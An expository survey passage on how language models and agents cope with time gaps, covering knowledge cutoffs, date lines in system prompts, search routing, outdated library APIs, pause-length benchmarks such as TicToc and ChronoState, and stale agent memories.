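Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, measured the effect on two older question-answering systems trained on answers from 2018. T5 answered from its weights, while DPR first retrieved passages from a copy of Wikipedia. The researchers used questions whose answers depend on time, and 48% of the answers had changed by 2021. They compared each system's confidence with its accuracy by sorting its answers into ten equal groups from least to most confident:

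calibration error = average over the ten groups of |average confidence − share correct|

They also chose a confidence level above which 55% of answers were correct in 2018, then checked how many answers above that level were correct in 2021.

| System | Answers from | Exactly correct | Calibration error | Correct above the chosen confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 2018 | 36.0% | 0.13 | 55.0% |
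| T5 | 2021 | 17.4% | 0.26 | 27.2% |
| DPR | 2018 | 37.9% | 0.22 | 55.0% |
| DPR | 2021 | 17.1% | 0.43 | 22.4% |

Accuracy fell by about half and calibration error doubled. About three quarters of the answers that passed a filter for confidence were now wrong. Retrieval did not help DPR, because its copy of Wikipedia was as old as the system.

Zhang and Choi's remedy is to predict how long each fact will last, and to lower confidence in facts that have probably expired:

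adjusted confidence = confidence × p(the fact lasts longer than the gap)

One method multiplies a system's confidence in an answer by the chance that the answer is still true. Suppose a system from 2018 answers two questions in 2021. It is 90% confident that the Burj Khalifa is the world's tallest building, and facts like this have a 95% chance of lasting more than three years, so its confidence drops only to about 85%. It is 80% confident about who sang the national anthem at the Super Bowl, but that answer has only a 10% chance of lasting three years, so its confidence drops to 8%. The method cut calibration error by 50% to 60%. It helps identify which old answers to withhold or look up, but it doesn't supply new ones.

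The adjustment needs the length of the gap, and a resumed system may have that wrong. Suppose that facts of a given kind change at a constant rate. Then

p(still true) = e^(−gap / average lifetime)

If 48% of answers change in three years, the average lifetime is about 4.6 years. The other two lifetimes in the table are invented for comparison.

| Average lifetime of the fact | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
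|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 37% | 14% | 0.2% | almost 0% |
| 4.6 years | 90% | 80% | 52% | 11% |
| 20 years | 98% | 95% | 86% | 61% |

If a model is restored after ten years but assumes that six months have passed, it would give a typical answer in the middle row a 90% chance of still being correct, when the right figure is 11%. These figures assume that facts change at a constant rate, which is a simplification. Elections, for instance, follow a calendar, so an office is much more likely to change hands in some months than in others.

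*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models are worse calibrated than base models, and attributes this to post-training, the training that makes a model helpful. The study also tests whether models rate the same answer as more likely to be correct when it appears as their own message rather than the user's. The overconfidence described in the title could matter for a resumed agent, which often starts by rereading its own earlier statements.

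Post-training can also teach a model to decline questions it may not be able to answer. In Pęzik and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of questions about events after the last boundary in their knowledge. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32%, and the small Gemma 3 4B 13%. These questions mostly name a particular event, which makes it fairly clear that the answer might be unknown, but the question about blood lead has no such sign. A model could therefore score well on refusing questions about recent news and still give an expired safety limit without any caveat.

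### Telling a model the date and its cutoff

The simplest remedy is to put the date and the model's cutoff in the system prompt, with instructions for handling the gap between them. Anthropic has published such prompts for its chat apps, including one for Claude Opus 3 (*Claude Opus 3 시스템 프롬프트*, a Korean page that prints the prompt in English) and one for Claude Opus 4.7, written in April 2026.

| Situation | Claude Opus 3 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
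|---|---|---|
| Stated cutoff | August 2023 | End of January 2026, for reliable knowledge |
| General approach | Answer as a well-informed person from August 2023 would to someone from the current date | The same, for January 2026 |
| Questions about current officeholders | No specific instruction | Give the latest known answer, note that it may be outdated and point to web search |
| Claims about events after the cutoff | No specific instruction | Avoid agreeing or disagreeing if search is off |
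| Mentioning the cutoff | Allowed when relevant | Only when relevant |

It is sensible to have the model imagine an informed person from the past, since that person would know that elections and product launches had happened since. But the short prompt leaves the model to work out what that person would do. The longer prompt adds rules for cases where models tend to fail, and its rule on later events would have excluded an answer like "That didn't happen." Anthropic's May 2026 version of the Opus 3 prompt still has the short wording from July 2024, although the model was by then 33 months past its cutoff.

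No published test seems to compare the two wordings, so their effect on accuracy is unknown. The longer prompt still depends on the model recognising that an answer could have changed. These prompts do not apply to Anthropic's API, so a developer who builds a medical or legal service on Claude has to write equivalent instructions.

OpenAI handles the API differently. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API without supplying one. It answered correctly, and did so again, in French, after he added his own system prompt. The forum post *TO OPENAI* reproduces what it describes as the hidden message, which begins with a cutoff of October 2024 and the date August 15, 2025. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* tells developers to leave the current date out of their prompts because the model already has it in UTC, the international reference time.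 It recommends adding a date only when a different one matters, such as the user's local date or the day a policy takes effect. The local date often differs from the UTC date. At 8 a.m. on October 8 in Auckland, for example, the UTC date is still October 7.

When the provider inserts the date, developers can't forget it, but the provider's mistakes also spread to their applications. According to users in the forum thread *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, the hidden prompt for GPT-5.4 gave June 2024 as the cutoff, and the model cited that date when it said it couldn't reliably state later facts. One user got news up to June 2025 from the same model without web search. If these reports are right, the wrong cutoff made the model withhold a year of knowledge it had. Another developer complains in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* that the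 hidden date conflicts with the date set in a test, which confuses some models but not others.

A developer who wants to update the date in a long session with GPT-6.2 should put it in a new message, as with Claude Fable 5.1. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, changing an earlier message makes the API drop the model's stored reasoning, which can make answers worse. The guide gives no specific advice on dates or cutoffs.

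Developers who use Google's Gemini API seem to have to supply the current date themselves. In *Does the Gemini API natively know the current date*, forum users conclude that the API does not provide it. Tabbit, a third-party site, reproduces instructions that Google published for Gemini 3 Flash. The instructions state the model's cutoff and require the model to use the supplied date when writing search queries, with the reminder "Remember it is 2026 this year." That reminder will be wrong from January 1, 2027 unless it is updated, and Tabbit advises replacing the year automatically.

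A date line can correct an outdated answer only if the model has the newer answer in its weights or can get it elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues' gains with LLaMA 2, for example, came from facts the model had already learned. For events after the cutoff, a date can at most lead the model to respond that it lacks the information or to look for a source.

People also prompt models to act as if their knowledge cutoff were earlier than it is. This could be an easy way to study resumed systems. To simulate a three-year gap, for example, a researcher could tell a model to disregard its last three years of knowledge. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* found that this works much better when a question asks directly about the later facts than when it asks about their consequences, and suggests two reasons. Some training text has no timestamp, so the model may not know which of its facts are too recent,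 and fine-tuning may never have included such prompts. The second reason fits the results for OLMo2, which followed a date line reliably only after fine-tuning on examples that had one. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) adds that models with stronger recall of later events often reveal more of them in their answers. A simulated gap may therefore be least realistic for the most knowledgeable models.

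### Search, and knowing when to use it

Search can supply facts from after the cutoff, which a date cannot, but only if it is run. CJR repeated WIRED's question on January 5, two days after the raid, and this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR concludes that the first failure came from the decision about when to search. One repeat is weak evidence, and OpenAI may have adjusted its service after the publicity. Still, it shows that ChatGPT could answer correctly despite a September 2024 cutoff once it searched.

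Searching takes time and computing power, so chatbots don't do it for every question. According to CJR, automated routing systems decide when to search based on features of the question and its context, and companies do not disclose how. Perplexity told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so spent fewer resources on the answer. CJR argues that a company that advertises up-to-date answers should treat this as a product defect and not leave users to guess when the search failed to run.

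Pęzik and colleagues warn that models with search may also fail to recognise questions that depend on the date without mentioning it. A person who asks for "the latest" price makes the need obvious. One who asks whether a blood test result is acceptable, or for a function that draws a histogram, does not. Zhang and Choi's predicted lifetimes offer a better criterion than the wording of the question, and they tried using them to decide when a system should retrieve documents. In general, a search is worthwhile when

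p(answer has changed) × cost of acting on an old answer > cost of searching

If answers stay correct for 4.6 years on average, about one in five has changed after a gap of one year. A search that takes a few seconds is then worthwhile for almost anything a person will act on. After a gap of ten years, a resumed system should look up nearly every fact that can change.

A model that finds the right information may still not use it. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to Python libraries, all released after December 2023. They gave 11 models a short description of each change, with or without the full documentation, and asked for a working example. The models were mostly small or old, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini.

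With only the description, 74.64% of the answers adopted the change at least in part, and 42.55% of those ran without error. Multiplying the two averages suggests that about a third of all answers did both. With the documentation, the share that ran rose to 66.36%. Asking the models to reason first or to check their own code added about 11 percentage points, and checking helped more.

Only a minority of the failures came from models reverting to the old version of the function. Among answers that ignored the change, 16.4% used the old version, while 42.1% left the function out. Among answers that used the updated function but did not run, wrong parameters were among the most common faults. Stronger models would probably make fewer such mistakes, so the 66.36% figure is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026, but it does show that models can fail to follow a document they are given.

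Documentation also seems to help in *LibEvoBench*, where adding a description of the required function raised scores by 10 to 20 points. Some of that gain has nothing to do with outdated knowledge, because the description also shows which function the programmer wanted, and this is hard to guess from unfinished code alone. Stating the library version as well brought no further improvement, which is the more informative result. The models changed their answers when given the version, but they had learned too little about it to make the right changes.

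Wang and colleagues found that asking models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, while restricting them to versions taken from an outside source substantially reduced the number of vulnerable ones. This is compatible with the result from *LibEvoBench*, because supplying a good version fixes a bad choice of version, but a model that has to know what a version contains also needs the matching documentation. An agent resuming work on a program should therefore first read which versions the project has installed, then look up the documentation for those versions.

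A general web search may return a page for the wrong version of a software library. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), a benchmark of tasks tied to particular library versions, describes a coding assistant called Zencoder that failed a task even though it could search the internet. The task needed a mathematical function that newer versions of the PyTorch library include but users of older versions have to take from SciPy. Ashik and colleagues report that leading models completed only 48% to 51% of the benchmark's tasks.

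Host software can also correct code after the model has written it. *GitChameleon 2.0* mentions a method called ReplaceAPI, which replaces known deprecated calls and had high success rates in earlier tests. It works even if the model does not detect the outdated calls. However, somebody has to keep the list of replacements current, and a replacement that suits the newest version may break a project on an old one.

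### Training on newer text, or on text with dates

Training adds new facts to a model's weights, so the model can use them without looking anything up. Developers rarely do this because it is expensive. Pęzik and colleagues also point to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages the model's existing knowledge.

One approach is to attach the year to each training text, as Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2022) did with T5 models in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*. Without the years, an earlier article and a later one that name different teams for the same basketball player seem to conflict, when both can be true. The method improved recall of facts from the training period and made the models' confidence more realistic on questions about later years. The researchers could also update the models with new data without retraining them from scratch.

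Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning in *Set the Clock* does less than retraining but costs less. It worked about as well as naming the year in the prompt. It can bring a model's default answers up to its cutoff, but it can't add later knowledge, and the preference it teaches for one year's answers will go out of date.

*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* addresses the related skill of judging what could have been known on a given date. It argues against deleting facts from a model for this purpose, because a fact that must be excluded for one question may be needed for the next. The immediate use is in forecasting tests, where a model must not draw on the outcome. A resumed system needs nearly the opposite skill of recognising that its knowledge belongs to an earlier date.

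Ordinary retraining gives the largest and most dependable gain for facts that became widely known before the new cutoff. In *LibEvoBench*, newer generations of models recovered part of the loss on evolving functions, but larger size alone did not have this effect. The three Qwen3.5 models improved with size but declined in parallel as the library versions became newer.

A recent cutoff, however, does not determine how a model treats unfamiliar information. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests whether models can tell real academic references from invented ones, including references to papers too new for their training data. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 59.5% of genuine references as fabricated. A higher-tier Gemini model with a comparable cutoff did much better. The study concludes that recent data is necessary but insufficient, and that training a model to handle uncertainty appears to matter more.

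Retraining also doesn't remove the lag between a model's cutoff and the information it tends to use. If a developer moves the cutoff forward by a year but the model still tends to recommend library versions from 9 to 31 months before the new cutoff, its recommendations will be a year newer but still old at release. They will then become more outdated until a new model replaces this one.

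## How agents misjudge the time that passes during a pause

Retraining shortens the gap between a model's knowledge and the present, but it doesn't help an agent notice how long a task has been on hold. Suppose a user asks an office agent how many toner cartridges are in the storeroom, and the agent checks an inventory tool and replies that there are 12. The user then writes, "Good, promise six of them to the Leeds office." The agent can go ahead if this message comes two minutes after the reply, but if it comes nine months later, the agent should check the storeroom again, because somebody has probably used the toner.

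Unless the host software adds a timestamp, the model receives exactly the same tokens in both cases, so the agent is as likely to check again after two minutes as after nine months. Call that probability q. The agent acts correctly with probability 1 − q after the short pause and q after the long one. If both cases count equally, its average is

½ × [(1 − q) + q] = ½

An agent that checks 90% of the time is right after 90% of long pauses and 10% of short ones, an average of 50%. A more capable model couldn't beat this average, because nothing in its input distinguishes long pauses from short ones. Real transcripts often contain some clue, such as a dated file or a user who mentions being back from parental leave, but an agent can't rely on one.

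### Counting tokens instead of seconds

A model does have access to the length of a text, which is loosely related to time. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, distinguish token time, which counts tokens, from clock time. They relate the two by a conversion rate:

clock time = number of tokens × seconds per token

A model could in principle estimate how long it has been writing from the amount of text, because it writes at a fairly steady rate. At 50 tokens per second, for example, 1,000 tokens take about 20 seconds. It can't estimate the length of a pause this way, because it produces no tokens while it waits for the user. The length of the user's next message doesn't help either, since one person may spend an hour on ten words and another may paste in a thousand words in a second.

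The researchers' first experiment tested whether models connect length with duration. They showed six open models 300 pairs of chatbot responses of very different lengths and asked which response in each pair took longer to generate. Some versions included timestamps. In others, the timestamps contradicted the lengths by showing that the shorter response had taken longer, which made it the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

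| Model | No timestamps | Timestamps agree with length | Timestamps contradict length | Contradictory timestamps plus token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7 | 76.8 | 47.7 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.8 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.3 | 93.5 | 74.0 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.8 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 87.9 | 99.2 | 98.0 | 94.3 |
| QwQ 32B | 91.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.1 |

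The first column shows that models associate longer texts with longer durations. This is knowledge about text, which a person could apply to two printed pages without having felt any time pass. The last column, which matters more for a resumed agent, shows that the four models without special training in reasoning often relied on the token counts even though the timestamps gave the answer directly. The two reasoning models almost always used the timestamps.

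The other two experiments put models under time pressure. When the researchers added a sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now" to 2,017 questions, answers became 5% to 11% shorter on average, depending on the question set. They acknowledge that the models may simply associate "quick" with "brief". In the last experiment, an agent had to find a bomb on an 8-by-8 grid within 300 simulated seconds, and every token of its reasoning used up some of that time. Llama 3.3 and QwQ reasoned less at each step as the countdown ran down. But neither experiment required a model to notice a pause, and in the last one the agent received the remaining time at every step.

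Newer models estimate their own running time well when they can read it in their session. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had three agents finish 23 tasks and then asked each how long it had taken. With its session intact, GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues from the transcripts, along with the model's encrypted reasoning, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.38. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were off by a factor of about 2.6 under the same conditions. Astra at first gave no number in 29 of 46 of these cases and had to be asked again for a best estimate.

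Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short science questions. Without those, the typical error on the stripped transcripts was a factor of 1.4 for Astra, 1.7 for Sol and 2.0 for Fable, so the amount of work in a transcript is a fair guide to how long the work took. Earlier in the year, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) reported errors by a factor of 5 to 10 in multi-step agent tasks. The length of a pause is harder to estimate than the durations in either test because a pause adds no work to the transcript.

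An agent can also check a clock too late. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told Fable 5.1 to spend 75 seconds on a question. It thought for ten minutes before first checking the time, then started counting from that reading and answered after 15 minutes. An agent that first checks a clock after a pause could make a similar mistake, because the reading doesn't show when its last step happened.

Pauses that an agent schedules for itself are easier to judge, because the command that starts the pause states its length. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers classified, the agent appeared to finish early and then slept until the requested time was nearly up or had passed. Astra ended 63% of all its runs within 5% of the requested time, compared with 39% for Sol and 4% for Fable. These runs did not test whether an agent notices a pause that someone else caused.

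### When people would check again

The first large test of that ability is TicToc, a dataset from *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025). In its 76 scenarios, an agent has tools for looking things up and, in some cases, for making changes such as bookings. The information changes slowly or never in 29 scenarios (airline baggage rules, for example), changes from time to time in 25 (hotel rooms), and can change within seconds or minutes in 22 (share prices).

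The researchers wrote example conversations by hand and used GPT-4o to generate more from them. After an automatic filter and a human check, 1,864 conversations remained. Each ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. For instance, a user may ask the agent to compare two prices it looked up earlier, or may repeat a booking request that failed.

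Each conversation has three versions that differ only in how long the user waits before sending the last message. The wait depends on the scenario. The table gives the typical value, with the permitted range in brackets.

| How fast the information changes | Short wait | Medium wait | Long wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 3 minutes (1–6) | 3 days (1–6) | 3 months (1–6) |
| From time to time | 3 minutes (1–6) | 3 hours (1–6) | 3 days (1–6) |
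| Quickly | 3 seconds (1–6) | 3 minutes (1–6) | 3 hours (1–6) |

At least five people judged each version, choosing whether the agent should answer directly or call a tool. The researchers dropped versions on which the judges were unsure, leaving 3,016 of 5,592. The judges agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. The remaining cases should therefore be fairly easy for a person. However, the judges stated preferences about invented situations, so the test cannot show whether a fresh tool call would have returned anything new.

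The score gives equal weight to the two kinds of case:

balanced score = ½ × (share of cases needing a tool in which the agent calls one + share of other cases in which it does not)

An agent that always calls a tool gets 100% on the first part and 0% on the second, for a score of 50%. An agent that never calls one, or that decides by coin toss, also scores 50%.

Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%, and most were close to chance. As in the toner example, the three versions of a conversation differ only in their timestamps, so without them a model can beat 50% only by using other clues. The most likely clue is the topic, since a share price is more likely to need checking again than a baggage rule.

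The researchers then put a timestamp at the start of every message. OpenAI's models and some of the larger Qwen3 models improved, but none scored above 65%. Most models called tools more often, both when they should have and when they shouldn't have. Suppose, with invented figures, that timestamps raise a model's tool calls from 30% to 55% of the cases where people want one, and from 25% to 40% of the cases where they don't. Its score rises only from 52.5% to 57.5% because it also makes many more unnecessary calls.

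Most models scored no better when the host software also stated the elapsed time, in words such as "2 minutes passed", and the rest gained at most a few percentage points, so difficulty in subtracting timestamps doesn't explain the low scores. The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the waits were of similar length. They may have used the number of turns as a rough measure of how old the information was. That measure fails in a long pause, because the number of turns stays the same even if the pause lasts nine months.

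A more direct explanation is that six Qwen3 models rarely mentioned time in their reasoning. Fewer than 4% of their reasoning traces quoted a timestamp, and only 9% to 16% contained any word about time. Letting these models reason before answering therefore brought little or no improvement. Some of the smaller models also failed to follow their own reasoning. The model with 1.7 billion weights concluded in 25% of cases that it should answer directly and then called a tool anyway, which accounted for 61% of its unnecessary calls. The three largest models did this in about 2% of cases.

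All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 65% ceiling is not an estimate for the systems of late 2026. TicToc tests waits of months only for information that changes slowly, so it has no case in which an agent returns to a share price or a hotel booking after half a year. Such cases might be easier, because the need to check is obvious. TicToc also scores only the agent's first decision, so it counts a call with the wrong arguments as a call and does not measure what the agent does with the result.

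### Reminders, rules and training

When Cheng and colleagues reminded agents in the system prompt that the environment might be dynamic and told them to "Be aware of the time elapsed," the reminder had little or no effect.

A longer prompt gave worked examples. A garden assistant that found the soil wet need not measure it again after five minutes, but should after four days. An agent that found an exam grade still pending should not check again seconds later, but should after a week. This prompt substantially raised the scores of OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, while most other models gained little or nothing. Unlike the reminder or a bare timestamp, the examples show how fast different things change, but a model apparently has to reason well to apply them to new topics.

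Training worked better. The researchers used direct preference optimisation, a method that shows a model two responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In simplified form, training reduces

loss = −log σ(β × (gain of preferred − gain of rejected) − margin)

Each "gain" is the change in a response's log-probability since training began. β sets how strongly the training weighs that change, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The margin was larger when the human judges agreed more strongly, so the model had to separate its two options most in the clearest cases.

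The researchers trained five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 50 scenarios and tested them on the other 26. All five improved substantially. Since no test scenario appeared in training, the models had learned something more general than which tools to call twice. But the same team created all the scenarios and added timestamps to them in the same way. An agent that has to infer a pause from a file date or a log entry may benefit less.

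Supplying the time and training a model to use it are separate steps, as with OLMo2 and the date in its system prompt, and the training may matter more.

### Supplying elapsed time outside the prompt

A timestamp in the prompt is ordinary text, so it can get lost in a long context, and a user or a web page can contradict it. *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate channel that feeds the number of elapsed seconds directly into a model's internal calculations. A trusted clock has to supply that number because the model doesn't measure the time itself.

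The system first converts the elapsed time into 31 numbers. Thirty are sines and cosines on scales from two seconds to a week, and the last is a logarithm that keeps rising with time. A small added module then adjusts the numbers h that represent each token inside the model:

h′ = h + a × (g × h + b)

Here g and b depend on the elapsed time, and a, which the module learns, controls how strongly they act. Training starts with a at zero, so the model at first behaves as it did before. The researchers kept the original weights of Qwen2.5 3B fixed. The trained parts, including a small adapter for choosing actions, make up 0.3% of the total.

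Each test item describes a situation and offers four actions. For example, a stored result may be valid for an hour, and the model has to choose whether to reuse or refresh it:

reuse if elapsed time < period of validity, otherwise refresh

Other items cover background jobs, deadlines, usage quotas and idle sessions, and some combine several of these. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs. Random guessing would score 25%.

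| Trained for the task | Elapsed time supplied | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Through the hidden channel | 93.1% |
| Yes | Hidden channel set to zero | 55.1% |
| Yes | Another item's time in the hidden channel | 33.2% |
| Yes, on prompts with the time | In the prompt | 98.9% |
| No | In the prompt | 37.4% |
| No | None | 37.3% |

The third row is the best evidence that the model uses the hidden channel. When the researchers supplied a wrong time that called for a different action, and that action was among the options, the model chose it in 88% to 92% of cases. A faulty clock therefore leads the model to the wrong action. When the prompt and the hidden channel disagreed, the model followed the hidden channel about 91% of the time, but it had no option to report the conflict.

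For accuracy alone, ordinary text was better than the hidden channel. The last two rows show a more extreme version of TicToc's result. Writing the elapsed time into the prompt did not help the untrained model, but a model trained on such prompts was almost always right. The researchers present the hidden channel as a separate input that a system can control and check independently of the prompt, and they don't claim that it is better than timestamps.

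The trained skill was also narrow. The model had seen the usage quota rule in training only in combination with other rules, and its accuracy fell to about 51% on items that dealt only with a quota. A few lines of conventional code would answer every item correctly.

ChronoState tests whether a model can use a duration, but it leaves out most of what makes a pause difficult. Each prompt states the relevant limit, so the model only has to compare two numbers, whereas an office agent has to judge for itself how many days a toner count stays valid. Every item also makes clear which event the elapsed time is measured from, and the longest elapsed time is only one week.

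### Returning after months

*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers longer pauses and newer models. In its main example, a user books a medical check-up for May 6 and saves notes that include advice to fast beforehand and a plan to rest tonight and continue preparing tomorrow. On June 5, the user returns and asks how to plan the evening. The agent should realise that the appointment date has passed and that the records don't show whether the check-up took place.

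The test sets the original conversation on March 1, 2026, so this user has been away for 96 days. In another version, the user returns after 186 days, which is 120 days after the appointment. The request and the saved notes stay the same, and only the clock tool's reading changes. The researchers simulated these pauses, but a real pause would reach the model in the same form. They collected 940 responses from five models, covering events such as visa interviews and thesis defences.

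The table covers cases where the agent returned after the event and had to ask for the date. Denominators vary because the automated judge could not settle every case. The last two columns count only responses in which the agent had called the clock.

| Model | Called the clock | Still treated the event as upcoming | Gave acceptable advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28 of 28 | 0 of 21 | 18 of 20 |
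| hy3 | 25 of 28 | 3 of 24 | 17 of 22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27 of 28 | 20 of 24 | 3 of 23 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 25 of 28 | 19 of 23 | 3 of 23 |
| qwen3-vl-plus | 0 of 28 | – | – |

Four of the five models almost always looked up the date, so they were more careful than the models in TicToc. Two of them then helped the user prepare for an appointment that was already over. In a separate test with explicit dates, all four answered at least 69 of 70 questions correctly, so they could do the arithmetic. The fifth model never checked the clock after the event and treated the event as upcoming in 25 of 26 cases.

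The failing models usually stated in their reasoning that the date had passed. They did so in 342 of the 346 responses with visible reasoning that the researchers examined across three versions of the test. In 116 of those 342 responses, the answer still treated the event as upcoming. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5 produced 111 of the 116. In the check-up example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash stated that May 6 had passed, then told the user to copy down the details for May 6 and try again tomorrow.

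Su and colleagues suggest that when the model rereads its saved notes, it may interpret words such as "tonight" and "tomorrow" relative to the current date. A plan to prepare "tomorrow" referred to a day that has since passed, but on June 5 the model could read it as a plan for June 6. They did not test this explanation separately. If it is right, an agent should write a date such as "March 2" in its notes instead of "tomorrow".

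The models were no less likely to mistake a past event for an upcoming one after a longer pause. When the host software had already placed a clock reading in the transcript, they made this mistake in 18 of 93 cases after 30 days and in 30 of the same 93 after 120 days. When they had to call the clock themselves, the rate was about the same after both pauses.

What the host software supplied made a large difference. Each row below compares the same models and events with and without the added information.

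| Information supplied | Event treated as upcoming without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Today's date in the user's request | 71 of 118 | 28 of 118 |
| A clock reading already in the transcript | 73 of 124 | 32 of 124 |
| Both dates and whether the event has passed | 73 of 123 | 0 of 123 |

The last row seems to conflict with TicToc, where stating the elapsed time barely helped. The results probably differ because a model told that "three months passed" must still infer whether that is long enough to matter for a particular piece of information, while a model told that the appointment date has passed does not. Host software can supply the second kind of statement for bookings, deadlines and anything else with a date attached, but not for the toner count, which has no expiry date.

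Explicit time information changes agents' behaviour in other settings too. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of agents negotiate the terms of a job. Agents told the remaining time at every turn reach different outcomes from agents that have to track it themselves.

Su and colleagues used synthetic conversations in Chinese, one wording of the final question, and a language model as the judge. When a second model judged whether answers treated the event as upcoming, it agreed with the first on 97% of the cases both could settle. None of the five models tested comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and no published test seems to cover how those companies' 2026 models handle a pause of months. Such results can also go out of date quickly, since in the cases above DeepSeek V4-Flash often made the error and V4.1-Flash never did.

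Correcting the date can also lead an agent to assume that the user attended the event. When the host software stated that the event had passed, 54% of the answers contained wording associated with completion, although nothing in the record showed that the user had attended. The share of answers that assumed attendance is lower, because the word search also counted cautious mentions. The supplied note covered only the dates. Adding "there is no record of whether the appointment took place" might help, and the same test could be used to check.

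## Saved state that is no longer true, and what to check before acting

An agent that knows it has been away for nine months still has to decide which of its saved items to trust. The office agent with the toner cartridges had probably saved more than a stock count when it stopped. The table lists the kinds of items it could have saved, with invented examples.

| Saved item | Example | What can happen during the pause |
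|---|---|---|
| Fact | The storeroom holds 12 cartridges | Staff use them |
| Plan | Send six to Leeds, then reorder | The Leeds office closes |
| Price | $70 per cartridge | The supplier raises it |
| Credential | A login token for the supplier's site | The token expires |
| Lock | The sole right to edit the inventory sheet | The lock times out and a colleague starts editing |
| Instruction | Buy only from the usual supplier | The company changes supplier |
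| Approval | A manager's consent to spend $840 on 12 more | The budget year ends, or the manager leaves |

An expired credential is the least dangerous of these, because the supplier's site rejects it and the agent gets an error. Most of the others cause no error. The supplier will accept an order at the new price, and the manager's approval looks the same in the transcript even if it no longer holds.

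An agent's record of its own work can also become untrue. *EA-Graph and the Upstream Drift Problem* (2026), a blog post about coding agents, describes an agent that tests a program with a library on Tuesday, finds that it works, and saves the result. On Wednesday, the library's maintainers release an incompatible version. On Thursday, the agent reads its note and reports that the program is "already tested", but the build fails.

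An agent can have current facts and still act on an outdated plan. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) describes a team of agents with shared notes. One agent derives an action from version 3 of a requirement, and another then saves version 4. The agent that has to act receives version 4 but still carries out the action derived from version 3. A resumed office agent could make the same mistake if it recounted the toner, found three cartridges, and still promised six to Leeds because that was its saved plan.

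### When a later message makes a memory untrue

Most research on outdated memories covers cases where the agent does receive newer evidence. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios in which a user's later message makes an earlier one untrue without contradicting it outright. They call this an implicit conflict and define it by two conditions:

later message + general knowledge ⇒ earlier belief is false

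no message states outright that the earlier belief is false

Some of the conflicts are direct, meaning that both messages concern the same thing. A user who lives in Seattle, for example, later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. Others are indirect. A user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg, which changes the commute although the message is about an injury. The researchers buried each pair of messages in up to 150,000 tokens of unrelated conversation and then ran three tests:

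- To see whether a model notices that the belief is outdated, they asked directly whether the user still cycles to work.
- To see whether it rejects a false premise, they asked for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day.
- To see whether it changes its behaviour, they asked for this week's commute plan and mentioned neither the bike nor the leg.

The table gives the percentage of acceptable responses, with direct conflicts before the slash and indirect ones after it. LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems that ran on GPT-4o mini.

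| System | Notices | Rejects the premise | Changes behaviour | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMEM | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

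Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which nearly always detected a direct conflict when asked about it, usually complied with requests based on the old belief. This is a problem for resumed agents because users rarely ask whether a memory is still true and instead ask for the next step, often in a request that contains the outdated assumption.

LightMem's failure occurs when it decides which old entries to update. It retrieved the newer message for 77.5% of the questions in the first two tests, so it usually had the evidence. But when a new message arrived, it classified only 3.3% of the related old entries it had recalled as needing an update. Both old and new entries therefore remained, and the old one usually ranked first.

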